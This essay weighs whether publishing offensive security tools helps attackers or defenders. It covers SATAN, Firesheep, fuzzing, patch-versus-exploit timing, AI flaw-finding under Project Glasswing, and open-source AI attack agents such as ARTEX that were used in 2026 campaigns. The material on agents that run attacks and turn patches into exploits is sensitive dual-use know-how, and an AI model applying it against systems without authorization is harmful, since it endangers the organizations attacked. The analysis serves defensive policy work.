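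Attackers still write many of their own tools. Of the 733 newly tracked malware families that Mandiant reported on some years ago, 86% were not publicly available, according to B2B Cyber Security's *Insights into the global cyber threat landscape*. This is compatible with heavy use of public tools, because the figure counts a family that one group used once the same as one used in hundreds of break-ins. A private family can also contain public parts, as Litvak repeatedly found.

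### What attackers gain

The most obvious benefit to attackers is that released tools save them work. Litvak explained that criminal groups have much less to spend than government ones, so they have a strong reason to take code that somebody else has written and tested. Attackers have long preferred this to building or buying their own tools. SecurityWeek's *Attackers Increasingly Abuse Open Source Security Tools* reported that Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, had seen groups turn to free programs such as BeEF, which tests web browsers.

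None of these sources measures how much time or money a released tool saves, or what attackers do with the savings. A gang that saves a month of programming might attack more companies, or it might carry out the same number of attacks at a bigger profit. Only the first would increase g, the formula's term for the proportional rise in attacks.

Released tools also help attackers hide their identity. When Litvak spoke to The Daily Swig, Turla, an espionage group that Western governments link to Russia, had been using Metasploit for two years to get into victims' networks. Turla could surely have written its own tool. But if an attempt with Metasploit failed, the group could withdraw and leave only traces of a program that thousands of people use, so the victim would not learn who had attacked.

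The formula assumes that an attacker who would have had an equivalent tool anyway gains nothing from a release. Turla is a counterexample. It wanted Metasploit because everyone else used it too, so a private copy of the same program would have been much less useful. The formula therefore understates what a popular release offers to skilled attackers, who may do the most damage.

Authorized testing also helps attackers hide, since a security team that finds Mimikatz on its network may have caught a criminal or its own consultant. Red Canary's *Top threats*, which ranks what the security company detected most widely among its customers in 2025, leaves out confirmed tests for this reason. Someone has to check each time whether the activity is a test, and an intruder can use the delay.

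Using popular tools can also make attackers easier to detect. In June 2020, Intezer searched for malware containing the MemoryModule library and found many Lazarus programs that almost no antivirus product had detected. The search would have missed these programs if Lazarus had written its own library.

The decline of Cobalt Strike is rough evidence of what would have happened if a given tool had never been released. Its share of Mandiant's investigations fell by more than 90% in four years, yet Sophos found that attackers mostly kept to their old methods in 2025, with little or no loss of success. This suggests that attackers can replace any single tool fairly easily, so releasing one more helps them less than adoption figures might imply. But they replaced Cobalt Strike partly with other public tools, such as AdaptixC2, so its decline shows little about what would happen if no one released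 such tools, and nothing about a tool that has no substitute.

The free password stealers Litvak examined are a small example of a release that probably made little difference, since attackers had better ones and didn't use the free ones. Attackers did adopt the free memory injection libraries, but that doesn't show that releasing them made a difference. Attackers may have chosen them only because they were good enough and cost nothing.

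A new agent framework could also make tools that are already public more useful to attackers. Sophos mentions two AI agents, HexStrike-AI and Villager, that launch attacks by running existing tools. MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020, updated May 2026), an entry in a catalogue of attack methods, lists an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems in which the intruders used open-source software. Litvak found that attackers avoided some powerful programs because they were hard to use. If an agent can work out how to run those programs, people who could never have used them on their own will be able to.

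## What defenders gain from released attack tools

An administrator can run a released attack program against the company's own machines to find the weak ones. Security staff can study it to learn what an attack looks like, students can practise with it, and a researcher can use it to embarrass a company that has ignored a flaw. Some tools also find unknown bugs, which developers can then fix before attackers discover them. How much these uses improve security depends mostly on what people do after running the tool.

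### Testing one's own systems

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. It probed computers over a network, listed those with well-known weaknesses and pointed the user to a patch or workaround, but did not break in. In their release note, Farmer and Venema called it a "two-edged sword" and said that intruders already had more powerful tools. They said they had such tools too, but were not giving them away.

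Many people expected the release to cause havoc. That day, The Independent quoted an industry newspaper that compared it to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". According to Time's *The Devil in the Network*, Silicon Graphics made Farmer choose between publishing the program and keeping his job as a security specialist, and he published it.

CERT/CC, a US team that collected reports of break-ins, examined an early copy of SATAN, a tool that scans networks for security weaknesses. In an advisory, the team explained that the weaknesses were old, but that an easy way to find them raised the threat to anyone who had not dealt with them. It also told administrators how to deal with each one. Administrators at the University of Pennsylvania planned to scan their own network on the morning of the release, before SATAN was due out at 2 p.m., according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *SATAN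 program may wreak havoc on Internet* (1995).

People downloaded tens of thousands of copies of SATAN in two days, and by the end of the week Time magazine could find no wave of attacks. One reason may be that SATAN was hard to run. Klaus, who had written a competing scanner, reported in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* (1995) that the program had crashed on a machine with 16 megabytes of memory.

A week is too short to judge the effect of SATAN's release. *Security Incidents on the Internet* (Howard, 1998) examines 4,299 incidents reported to CERT/CC between 1989 and 1995. The number of incidents had been growing by 41% to 62% a year, but it fell slightly in 1995, when SATAN was released. The fall is some evidence against a disaster, but it is weak because monthly reports had already peaked in early 1994. Howard also warns that such counts are a poor measure of security, since one incident may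 involve two sites and another more than a thousand.

SATAN may also have helped attackers choose targets. CERT/CC's *CERT Summary CS-95:01* (July 1995) described a large increase in attacks on NFS, a file-sharing system that SATAN checked for weaknesses. Many of the attacks succeeded, and programs to automate them had become widespread. However, the summary does not mention SATAN, which did not carry out attacks itself.

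The benefits are just as hard to see. Late in 1996 Farmer used an extended version of SATAN to scan several hundred random computers and about 1,700 prominent websites, including those of banks, newspapers and government agencies. *Shall We Dust Moscow?* (Farmer, 1996) reported serious potential weaknesses at nearly two-thirds of the prominent sites, about twice the rate among the random ones. Garfinkel (1996), in *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack*, reported that 31% of the prominent sites were highly vulnerable and another 34% somewhat vulnerable. Venema thought these figures were conservative because the program recognized only widely known problems.

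Twenty months after the release of SATAN, a free and famous program for finding these holes, most of the prominent sites still had some. Few of them seem to have been watching for scans either. *Testing methodology*, part of the same survey, reports three emails to Farmer from people who had noticed his scans, although programs for detecting SATAN were freely available. Nobody had done a comparable survey before the release, so SATAN may still have helped a good deal. But to benefit, an owner had to hear of it, own a machine that could run it, understand the results and install the patches, and some owners dropped out at each step.

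### Forcing a company to act

Sometimes the owner of a system knows about a weakness and doesn't fix it. In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, an add-on for the Firefox browser, to push websites to fix one such weakness. When someone logs in to a website, the site sends the browser a cookie, a piece of data that identifies the user on every later page. Many sites encrypted the password but not the cookie, so anyone on the same open Wi-Fi network could copy the cookie and use the account.

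Firesheep listened for cookies and displayed the names and photos of the people they belonged to. Double-clicking a photo logged the Firesheep user in as that person. Butler (2010) explained in *Firesheep* that the only effective fix was for sites to encrypt everything with HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol. In slides presented that December, also titled *Firesheep*, Butler and Gallagher (2010) pointed out that this kind of encryption dated from 1994 and that companies had ignored the problem for years. Esguerra, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agreed that experts had long been concerned. Telling the companies privately would therefore have given them no new information.

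Several large sites then changed their practice:

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| January 2010 | Gmail encrypts all pages by default |
| October 2010 | Butler releases Firesheep |
| January 2011 | Facebook offers full encryption as an option |
| March 2011 | Twitter offers it as an option |
| Early 2012 | Twitter makes it the default |
| Late 2012 | Facebook starts making it the default, first in North America |
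| July 2013 | Facebook reports that it is the default for everyone |

A fair guess is that Firesheep brought forward by some months, perhaps a year, a move to HTTPS that was already under way, though SC Media called it a turning point. It probably hurried Facebook and Twitter into offering HTTPS as an option, since Facebook acted within three months on a problem it had neglected for years. But it cannot explain Gmail's switch to HTTPS, which came nine months earlier. According to eWeek's *Twitter Enables HTTPS for All Users*, Google acted after outsiders had intercepted Gmail login details, and privacy advocates had also been pressing companies to encrypt. It is also hard to give Firesheep much credit for HTTPS defaults that arrived more than two years later.

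The long wait for a default mattered because most people never change a setting. eWeek noted that Facebook had buried its encryption option deep in the security pages. About 35% of use was encrypted before the company began switching people over, according to Facebook's *Secure browsing by default* (2013). Facebook's engineers then protected the remaining users, who didn't need to understand cookies.

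Meanwhile anyone in a café could take over a stranger's account. The Harvard Crimson's *A Woolly Decision* (2010) approved of Butler's aim but called the manner of release damaging, because inexperienced people were using Firesheep to hijack accounts. Nobody seems to have counted the victims, so we can't weigh them against the people who were protected because sites adopted encryption sooner. The case for the release is that a handful of companies could fix the problem for hundreds of millions of users at once, and protecting that many people even a few months sooner is worth a lot.

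Microsoft's changes to Windows after Mimikatz followed the same pattern more slowly. A working attack can also persuade people inside a company whom a written warning did not. Miessler argues in *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control* that red teams, who test security by acting as attackers, use released tools to convince their company's defenders that a threat is serious.

### Detections and training

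A detection is a rule that lets security software recognize a tool by its code or behaviour. Defenders can write the rule much more easily when they have the tool's source, because they can run the attack repeatedly and see what traces it leaves. IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* describes the usual cycle, in which one person writes up a technique, another builds a tool for it and a third develops the detections.

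One detection rule can cover many attack tools. Sophos' *How I learned to stop worrying and love grey hat tools* reports that most of the tools it tracked relied on one of very few core tools to generate the code that runs on the victim's computer. A defender who can recognize a core tool's output can also catch variants that criminals later build on it.

A detection rule helps only the computers it reaches. An antivirus company's rule may reach millions of customers in the next update, while a rule that a bank's security team writes for its own network protects only that bank. A tool's author can make wide distribution more likely by publishing detection rules and countermeasures with the code, as SoS-VO's *Are Researchers Helping Criminal Groups?* recommends. This takes the author some work but doesn't burden legitimate users.

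The training argument is mostly that released tools help people enter the field. The security blogger scriptjunkie (2019) argued in *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* that free code lets people without money learn current techniques and then show employers their skills by releasing code of their own. IBM likewise credits the culture of sharing with giving beginners a clear path into the field. Neither offers figures, and it would be difficult to work out how many break-ins an extra trained defender prevents.

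Some training doesn't need public tools. The volunteers who attack student teams in the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest, keep most of their tools private and release pieces over time to help defenders, according to *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, a 2019 blog post. The students still face realistic attacks. A teenager teaching herself at home has no such volunteers, so she would lose the most if authors stopped publishing their tools.

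### Finding bugs before attackers do

Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of odd or damaged inputs until one makes it crash. A crash often points to an error that an attacker could exploit. Early fuzzers mostly generated inputs at random. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), which the security researcher Michał Zalewski released in 2013, records which parts of the program each input reaches. When an input reaches new code, AFL keeps it and modifies it further, gradually reaching deeper into the program. Zalewski kept a public list of bugs found with AFL, including some in Firefox and OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses for encryption.

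AFL is the closest case here to a general-purpose AI engineering tool. It contains no exploit, has no particular target, and works equally well for a developer and for a spy trying to break into a system.

In 2016 Google started OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously runs fuzzers on open-source projects that enrol. One of its engines is AFL++, a fork of AFL. When an input causes a crash, the service sends the project a report with details such as the range of changes that introduced the bug. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) explains that these reports stay private for 90 days or until the project fixes the bug, which gives maintainers time to work on a fix before others can read the report.

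By May 2025, Google's OSS-Fuzz service had helped identify and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, and its page still listed those figures as the latest in September 2026. These figures are better than any available for SATAN or Firesheep because they include repairs. When a shared library is repaired, every product that uses it can also adopt the new version.

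Still, these figures don't show how many attacks were prevented. Attackers would never have found many of these bugs, and developers would have found some of them without Google. Nobody knows how many flaws attackers have found with AFL, because they have good reason to keep them secret.

Defenders probably gained more from the OSS-Fuzz service than from the release of AFL, which gave attackers the same good fuzzer. OSS-Fuzz provided defenders with computing power, private reports and a staff to keep it running. If nobody had funded such a service, well-funded attackers might have made more use of AFL than the volunteers who maintain most open-source software.

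Even a service this large misses bugs or finds them late. *Raise or Check?* (2026) cites an analysis in which the median bug was fixed about two days after OSS-Fuzz detected it, but 324 days after the change that introduced it. Fuzzing can also stop unintentionally, because about 9% of attempts to build the projects for testing fail, according to research that *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) reviews. In 2026 FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* listed 62 vulnerabilities its researchers had reported in 26 projects, most of them found by examining how projects were set up for OSS-Fuzz. One low-severity flaw in OpenSSL had gone unnoticed for 25 years.

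Finding more bugs also creates work for the people who have to fix them, many of them unpaid. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, announced that OSS-Fuzz would now attach patches written by CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, to eligible reports on C and C++ projects. An automated system tests each patch, and for now Google engineers review it before the maintainers see it. They do this because maintainers already receive large numbers of AI-written patches that aren't worth the time it takes to check them. A released agent framework that finds bugs but leaves the repairs to others could easily add to maintainers' workload.

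### The dispute of 2019 and 2020

In late 2019, Andrew Thompson of Mandiant argued that unrestricted release of offensive security tools did more harm than good. He accepted that the tools improve security when testers use them, and objected only to publishing them online for anyone to take. The argument lasted months, largely on Twitter, and people on both sides were often rude.

Thompson's supporters cared most about attackers' costs. Defenders had spent a decade trying to make break-ins more expensive, as TechRadar's *Security community tools help intruders* put it, and free tools removed one of the intruder's main expenses. Opponents answered that capable attackers would build their own. In *Adding to the Dialogue*, a blog post on Thompson's side, daniel-infosec considered this the best objection but replied that a gang that spends its budget on programmers has less left for attacks.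 Both sides may be right about different attackers, since a state agency would barely notice the expense. The Intezer study left open how much a gang saves and what it does with the savings.

Another reply to Thompson was that defenders are better off facing tools they know. The security researcher Amit Serper argued that if state-backed groups couldn't use PowerShell Empire, a public framework for controlling hacked computers, they would create something unknown. That is plausible for groups with good programmers. But a familiar tool is easier to catch only if defenders have a way to detect it, and daniel-infosec thought most organizations could barely manage basic security compliance. He suggested surveying organizations of many sizes and industries on whether and how quickly they can respond to a new tool, which would do more to settle this dispute than further argument.

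Opponents of restriction also argued that it doesn't work because restricted tools leak. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* gives two examples. The makers of Cobalt Strike vetted their buyers, yet most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet ran cracked copies. The US National Security Agency, which presumably guards its secrets better than any software company, lost a set of its hacking tools to a group called the Shadow Brokers, who published them.

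The examples show that popular or valuable tools tend to get out eventually, but not how many attackers went without them in the meantime, which is what a restriction is supposed to achieve. The second example also undermines the wider case for release. Criminals used one of the leaked exploits in WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in 2017, so public access to a powerful tool did help attackers. The post argues that the leak and the patches let security-aware organizations protect themselves, but WannaCry mostly hit organizations that were not security-aware.

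Part of the dispute was over questions that a survey can't answer, namely whether only professionals should have access to attack tools and how far an author is to blame for what a stranger does with published code. daniel-infosec conceded that restricting tools would mean deciding who counts as a professional, but he thought this was fine because medicine does the same with prescription drugs. His opponents thought it would create a closed club.

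The most important disagreement was about whether released tools help weak defenders. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* claims that limiting access "only handicaps the weakest and most vulnerable". But the notes to a podcast, *2020-009-Dave Kennedy, Offensive Tool release (Part 1)* (2020), quote a defender who was struggling to keep up with new releases despite a budget in the millions and a dozen full-time detection staff. The defender asked how this race could be helping smaller organizations. Farmer's survey supports the doubt, since a free tool does little for people who will never run it.

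Weak defenders can gain a great deal from tools they have never heard of. Facebook's users got encryption, and OpenSSL's users got repaired code, because the people maintaining the software made one change that reached everyone. Without someone to do this, a release mainly helps organizations that can afford staff to work with it, and these could often have built or bought something similar. Before counting on a benefit to defenders, a research group deciding whether to publish its agent framework could ask who will run it on widely used software, who will write the fixes, and how those fixes will reach weak defenders such as a village school.

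## How fast defenders patch and attackers exploit

A patch protects the computers that install it but also helps attackers break into the rest. An attacker can compare the program before and after the fix, see which lines changed, work out what was wrong with them, and write an exploit for machines still running the old version. If someone has already published an exploit, the attacker can skip that work. Owners then have to install the fix before attackers reach them. The harm formula uses a single figure for uptake, so it leaves out this race between owners and attackers.

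### How quickly makers release a patch

Researchers who publish flaws have long argued that publicity makes companies hurry, as it seems to have done after Firesheep. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws. Once a flaw was public, a maker that had not yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. If the daily chance stays constant, an average wait of 100 days shrinks to about 40. Makers also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects were faster than companies with closed code.

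That is a large effect, but for those 40 days attackers know about the flaw and owners have no patch to install. Current practice is meant to keep pressure on makers without leaving this gap. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the convention as publishing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or around 45 days after a patch if one comes out sooner. A deadline works well on a company that could fix the flaw and hasn't bothered, but much less well on a volunteer who already has hundreds of reports waiting.

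### How quickly owners install it

*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa et al., 2015) followed 1,593 flaws in ten popular programs, such as browsers and document readers, on 8.4 million computers over five years. When an exploit came out, typically no more than 14% of the vulnerable computers had the patch. Only 28% of patches reached 95% of vulnerable computers during the study. Programs that updated themselves did much better.

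The study also covered 80 flaws in code that two programs shared. The second program got its patch up to 118 days after the first, with a median gap of 11 days. During that gap, an attacker could learn about the flaw from the first patch and exploit it in the program that was still unpatched.

These figures are out of date for browsers, which now mostly update automatically. Servers are harder to update because someone often has to test the patch and restart a system that other people depend on. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL announced in April 2014, let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including passwords. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) used repeated internet scans to track patching. It estimated that between 24% and 55% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular sites were vulnerable at first. Two days after the announcement, 11% were still vulnerable.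 Patching levelled off after about two weeks, and 3% remained vulnerable almost two months after the announcement.

Heartbleed was close to a best case for defenders because it was on the evening news and the fix was simple. Even so, researchers saw the first attempts to exploit it within a day. They also emailed the operators of servers that were still vulnerable. A week or so later, about 40% of those they contacted first had patched, compared with 27% of those they had not yet contacted. Apparently many of the remaining operators didn't know their servers were vulnerable.

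Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* has more recent figures. It tracks flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as known to be used by attackers. More than 13,000 organizations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) provides some of the data behind Verizon's report. Abbasi works for Qualys, a security company that gave Verizon more than a billion records, each about one flaw on one machine. In 2025, 35% of these cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024, and 9% had no near-term prospect of closing. Yet the median case took nine days from detection to repair, the same as before. Verizon's figure is much longer, at 43 days, probably because it measures the time until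 an organization has fixed its last machine.

Abbasi blames the slowdown on the amount of work, since organizations closed more cases than ever but the total grew by 78% in a year, to 527 million. Some of that growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines. The company also sells products for managing repairs, so it benefits from the conclusion that manual patching can't keep up. But Verizon's report also found an increase, with the typical organization facing about 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*.

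### How quickly attackers begin

Some attackers exploit flaws, called zero-days, before the software's maker knows about them or has a patch. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 such flaws. Attackers had used them for an average of ten months before disclosure, usually against few targets. After disclosure, the number of attacks using a flaw rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Disclosure allowed any criminal to copy the attacks, but computer owners also needed it to protect themselves from the original attackers.

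Householder and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, found that only about 4% of flaws had a public exploit within a year of disclosure. But attackers were seven times as likely to use a flaw if exploit code existed for it, according to *Prioritization to Prediction* (2018), by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute.

Part of this difference arises because people write exploits for flaws that are worth attacking. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a statistical model of which flaws attackers will use, partly adjusts for this by including factors such as the product's maker and the type of flaw. In its first version, from 2019, published demonstration code multiplied the estimated odds of attack by about 4.5, and a ready-to-use exploit multiplied them by about 7.4. These figures are still correlations. The model omits some of what makes a flaw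 attractive to attackers, so publishing an exploit probably raises the odds by less.

Mandiant measures the average time to exploit from the release of the patch. The early figures below are from SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* and Information Security Buzz, and the last two are from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

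| Period | Average time to exploit |
| --- | --- |
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| By early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

A negative average means that attacks came before the patch on average, so it partly reflects the share of flaws that were zero-days, which rose from 62% in 2021–2022 to 70% in 2023. If attackers used half of all flaws 24 days before the patch and the other half ten days after it, the average would be −7 days, yet for half the flaws owners would still have ten days to act. The series is good evidence that attackers now strike earlier, but weaker evidence that they have become faster at turning patches into exploits.

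Rapid7, another security company, measures how long a flaw takes to enter CISA's catalogue. In one year the median fell from 8.5 to 5 days and the mean from 61 to 28.5 days. The mean is much larger because a few flaws go unused for months. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported Rapid7's figures for the third quarter of 2026. An owner who patches once a month is therefore too late for most of the flaws that attackers use.

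### What an earlier start costs

A simple model can show how much the attackers' delay matters. Suppose that the share of machines without a patch halves every 30 days, so that after *t* days it is 2^(−t/30). Attacks start on day T and continue. Exposure is the average number of days that a machine spends unpatched while attacks are under way. Adding up the unpatched share from day T onwards gives:

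Exposure = (30 / ln 2) × 2^(−T/30) ≈ 43.3 × 2^(−T/30) days

If attacks start on day 60, exposure is 10.8 days. If they start on day 5, it is 38.6 days, about 3.6 times as long, even though owners patch just as quickly. If attacks start seven days before the patch (T = −7), every machine is vulnerable for those extra days, so exposure is 43.3 + 7 = 50.3 days. The last column below shows the results if owners patch three times as fast.

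| Attacks start | Exposure if unpatched share halves every 30 days | Exposure if it halves every 10 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 60 | 10.8 days | 0.2 days |
| Day 30 | 21.6 days | 1.8 days |
| Day 5 | 38.6 days | 10.2 days |
| Day 0 | 43.3 days | 14.4 days |
| Day −7 | 50.3 days | 21.4 days |

Owners who used to face attacks from day 60 and now face them from day 5 would have to patch about three times as fast to be as safe as before. When attacks start a week before the patch is released, even instant patching leaves seven days of exposure. Owners would need other defences for those days, such as taking a vulnerable service off the internet.

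The Qualys figures suggest that real patching is faster than in the model at first and then much slower. The model leaves 52% of machines unpatched on day 28, where Qualys found 35%. But the model falls below 9% after 104 days, while about 9% of cases in the Qualys data seem to stay unpatched. If CISA's listing date is used as the patch date, both Qualys figures fit a curve in which 9% of machines never get the patch and the unpatched share of the rest halves every 15.5 days.

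On that curve, moving the first attack from day 60 to day 5 raises exposure over a year from about 29 days to 49, a factor of 1.7 instead of 3.6. Most of that exposure comes from machines that nobody ever patches, which even a slow attacker can reach. A faster exploit does the most harm to owners who patch within a few weeks, because it can arrive before they patch.

In this model, publishing an exploit brings T forward for one flaw, but an agent framework that is good at writing exploits from patches could bring T forward for every flaw discovered from then on. The framework could also shorten the halving time for every flaw if owners used it to test patches and install them sooner.

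### AI on the attackers' side

Most of the fall in Mandiant's average time to exploit came before AI contributed much to it. The average was already down to five days in 2023, when models were far weaker. Even for 2025, Mandiant attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures and did not regard AI as the direct cause of the year's breaches.

There is more evidence of AI's influence in 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a North Korean group, APT45, that sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and check that exploits for them worked. Google thought building such a large collection of exploits would be impractical without AI. The report also describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it widely to get past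 the second login step of a popular administration tool, but Google warned the tool's maker and may have stopped them.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, found that monthly disclosures doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026). Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate was about two-thirds higher. Google attributed the rise to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws rather than to a surge in new zero-days. Its researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare software versions and turn patches into exploits.

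If they are right, the speed of patching matters more than one would conclude from Mandiant's negative averages, because owners can patch in time when attackers have to wait for the patch's release. In open-source projects, attackers may not have to wait for it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can build working exploits from public clues about a flaw. Open-source developers often work on a fix in public, so an agent that watches their code could start building an exploit before they release the patch. Agreements to keep a flaw quiet until release day would then protect owners much less.

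### Project Glasswing

AI also helps defenders find flaws first. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search important software for flaws. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release publicly. By late May, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

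Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results because companies often fix their own software without publishing details. More is public about open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. It pays security firms to check some of the findings before they go to the maintainers. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count, which stood as follows on November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
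| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers received 3,225 of the reported findings directly, without outside review, in some cases because they had asked for them. The reported findings are therefore not a subset of the reviewed ones. Work is piling up at more than one stage. The firms have reviewed only 17% of the findings, and many that they confirmed have not yet reached maintainers because Anthropic and the firms lack the capacity to report them. Maintainers have patched 12% of the findings they received.

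Critics think Project Glasswing's results are poor. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic wanted people to trust data it would not release. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes, and only 15 new ones since early September. Another count is 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced the disagreement to VulnCheck counting only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. The larger figure includes every flaw for which the maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, and Cornelißen thinks this explains its sharp tone.

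The larger count supports a milder version of the criticism. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches, and that about 2,560 of 26,153 findings (9.8%) had reached maintainers. Two months later there were 208 more patches and about 2,500 more reports, or about twelve new reports for each new patch. Roughly half of all the reports were less than two months old, so many more patches are probably on the way, but the backlog was still growing quickly.

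VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 published flaws it could credit Anthropic with finding. It takes this as a sign that the flaws were less dangerous than advertised. That may be so, but the number would also be low if maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers found them.

### Whether finding or fixing is the bottleneck

Anthropic says that progress used to depend on how fast people could find flaws, and now depends on how fast they can verify, disclose and patch them. Google's OSS-Fuzz service reached a similar point when it began attaching AI-written patches to its reports. The evidence supports Anthropic's claim for widely used software that capable models have already searched. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

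Maintainers spend some of their time on avoidable work. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way, according to Garrity. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent hours on five flaws that Mythos had labeled as confirmed. Only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. By late October the curl project was receiving so many reports from all sources that it stopped accepting private ones about low- and medium-severity flaws.

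A maintainer may spend an afternoon on a false alarm, while an attacker only runs a test that fails. Careful checking before a report is sent moves that work from the maintainer to the finder. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that checks each finding and reports it with evidence the maintainer can follow. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The comparison favours its author and covers only 15 projects, whose maintainers may have had more time to spare than curl's.

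How quickly a flaw gets patched seems to depend as much on who owns the code as on the quality of the vulnerability report. Business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Anthropic's scanning and repair product in the three weeks after its release to them, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched under Glasswing by November. Anthropic explained that the customers were mostly fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Models can evidently help write patches quickly when someone has the authority and time to accept them. Anthropic now plans to shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

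Installing patches may be the hardest part to speed up. Anthropic's count of 629 covers patches that maintainers have released, whether or not owners have installed them. Attackers also learn from each patch about a flaw that perhaps none of them knew. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, found that attacks spiked after software makers patched flaws that had not been public before. A browser maker can send a fix to nearly everyone within days, usually before attackers exploit the flaw. But if no one has updated a hospital server since 2023, releasing a patch for its software may only make an attack more likely.

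## Open-source AI agents used in attacks in 2026

A hospital server that nobody has updated since 2023 may have survived because no skilled attacker had time for it. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) explains why Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, thinks this protection is ending. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only crude automated scans. Agents cost little to run, so an attacker can now send one through the old websites and forgotten programs of organizations that human attackers would have ignored.

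Several of the agent frameworks that attackers used in 2026 were free to download, and most were published for authorized testing. These attacks are the best evidence so far of what attackers do with a capable agent framework once it is public.

### ARTEX

ARTEX is an agent framework for offensive security. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a group of AI agents tries to reach it with little further help. The developer, who goes by Autumn-27, is a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, according to Greig. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert from November 13, dates the tool's release on the code-sharing site GitHub to July, while Greig gives August. The developer said that ARTEX was for authorized tests within an agreed scope.

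Attackers were using ARTEX by August. The alert lists targets in banking, government, energy, healthcare and other sectors around the world, and warns that ARTEX lets people with very little technical skill run complex attacks on several targets at once. In some intrusions, attackers went from first targeting a victim to gaining privileged access, roughly an administrator's level of control, in under three hours.

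On October 8, after reports of abuse, ARTEX's developer withdrew the code and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. Forks and archived copies stayed online, and the FBI mentions a paid edition, ARTEX PRO. In early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles, the web pages used to run the tool, on the open internet. The FBI thought the true number was probably much higher, because consoles behind firewalls can't be seen from outside.

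Security companies and the FBI have described a few campaigns in some detail:

| Campaign | Tool | Targets | Known result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, through the software company ConnectWise | ARTEX | Sign-in attempts at more than 2,250 customers' cloud accounts | Privileged access in several attacks |
| Vapor Panda, a group based in China | ARTEX | More than 200 organizations, including foreign ministries | Malware at nine |
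| Attacks for money on South Korean financial institutions | ARTEX | Number not given | Personal data of about 67,000 people stolen |
| Chinese-speaking attackers | Cairn | At least 19 organizations | Access or data at 10 |

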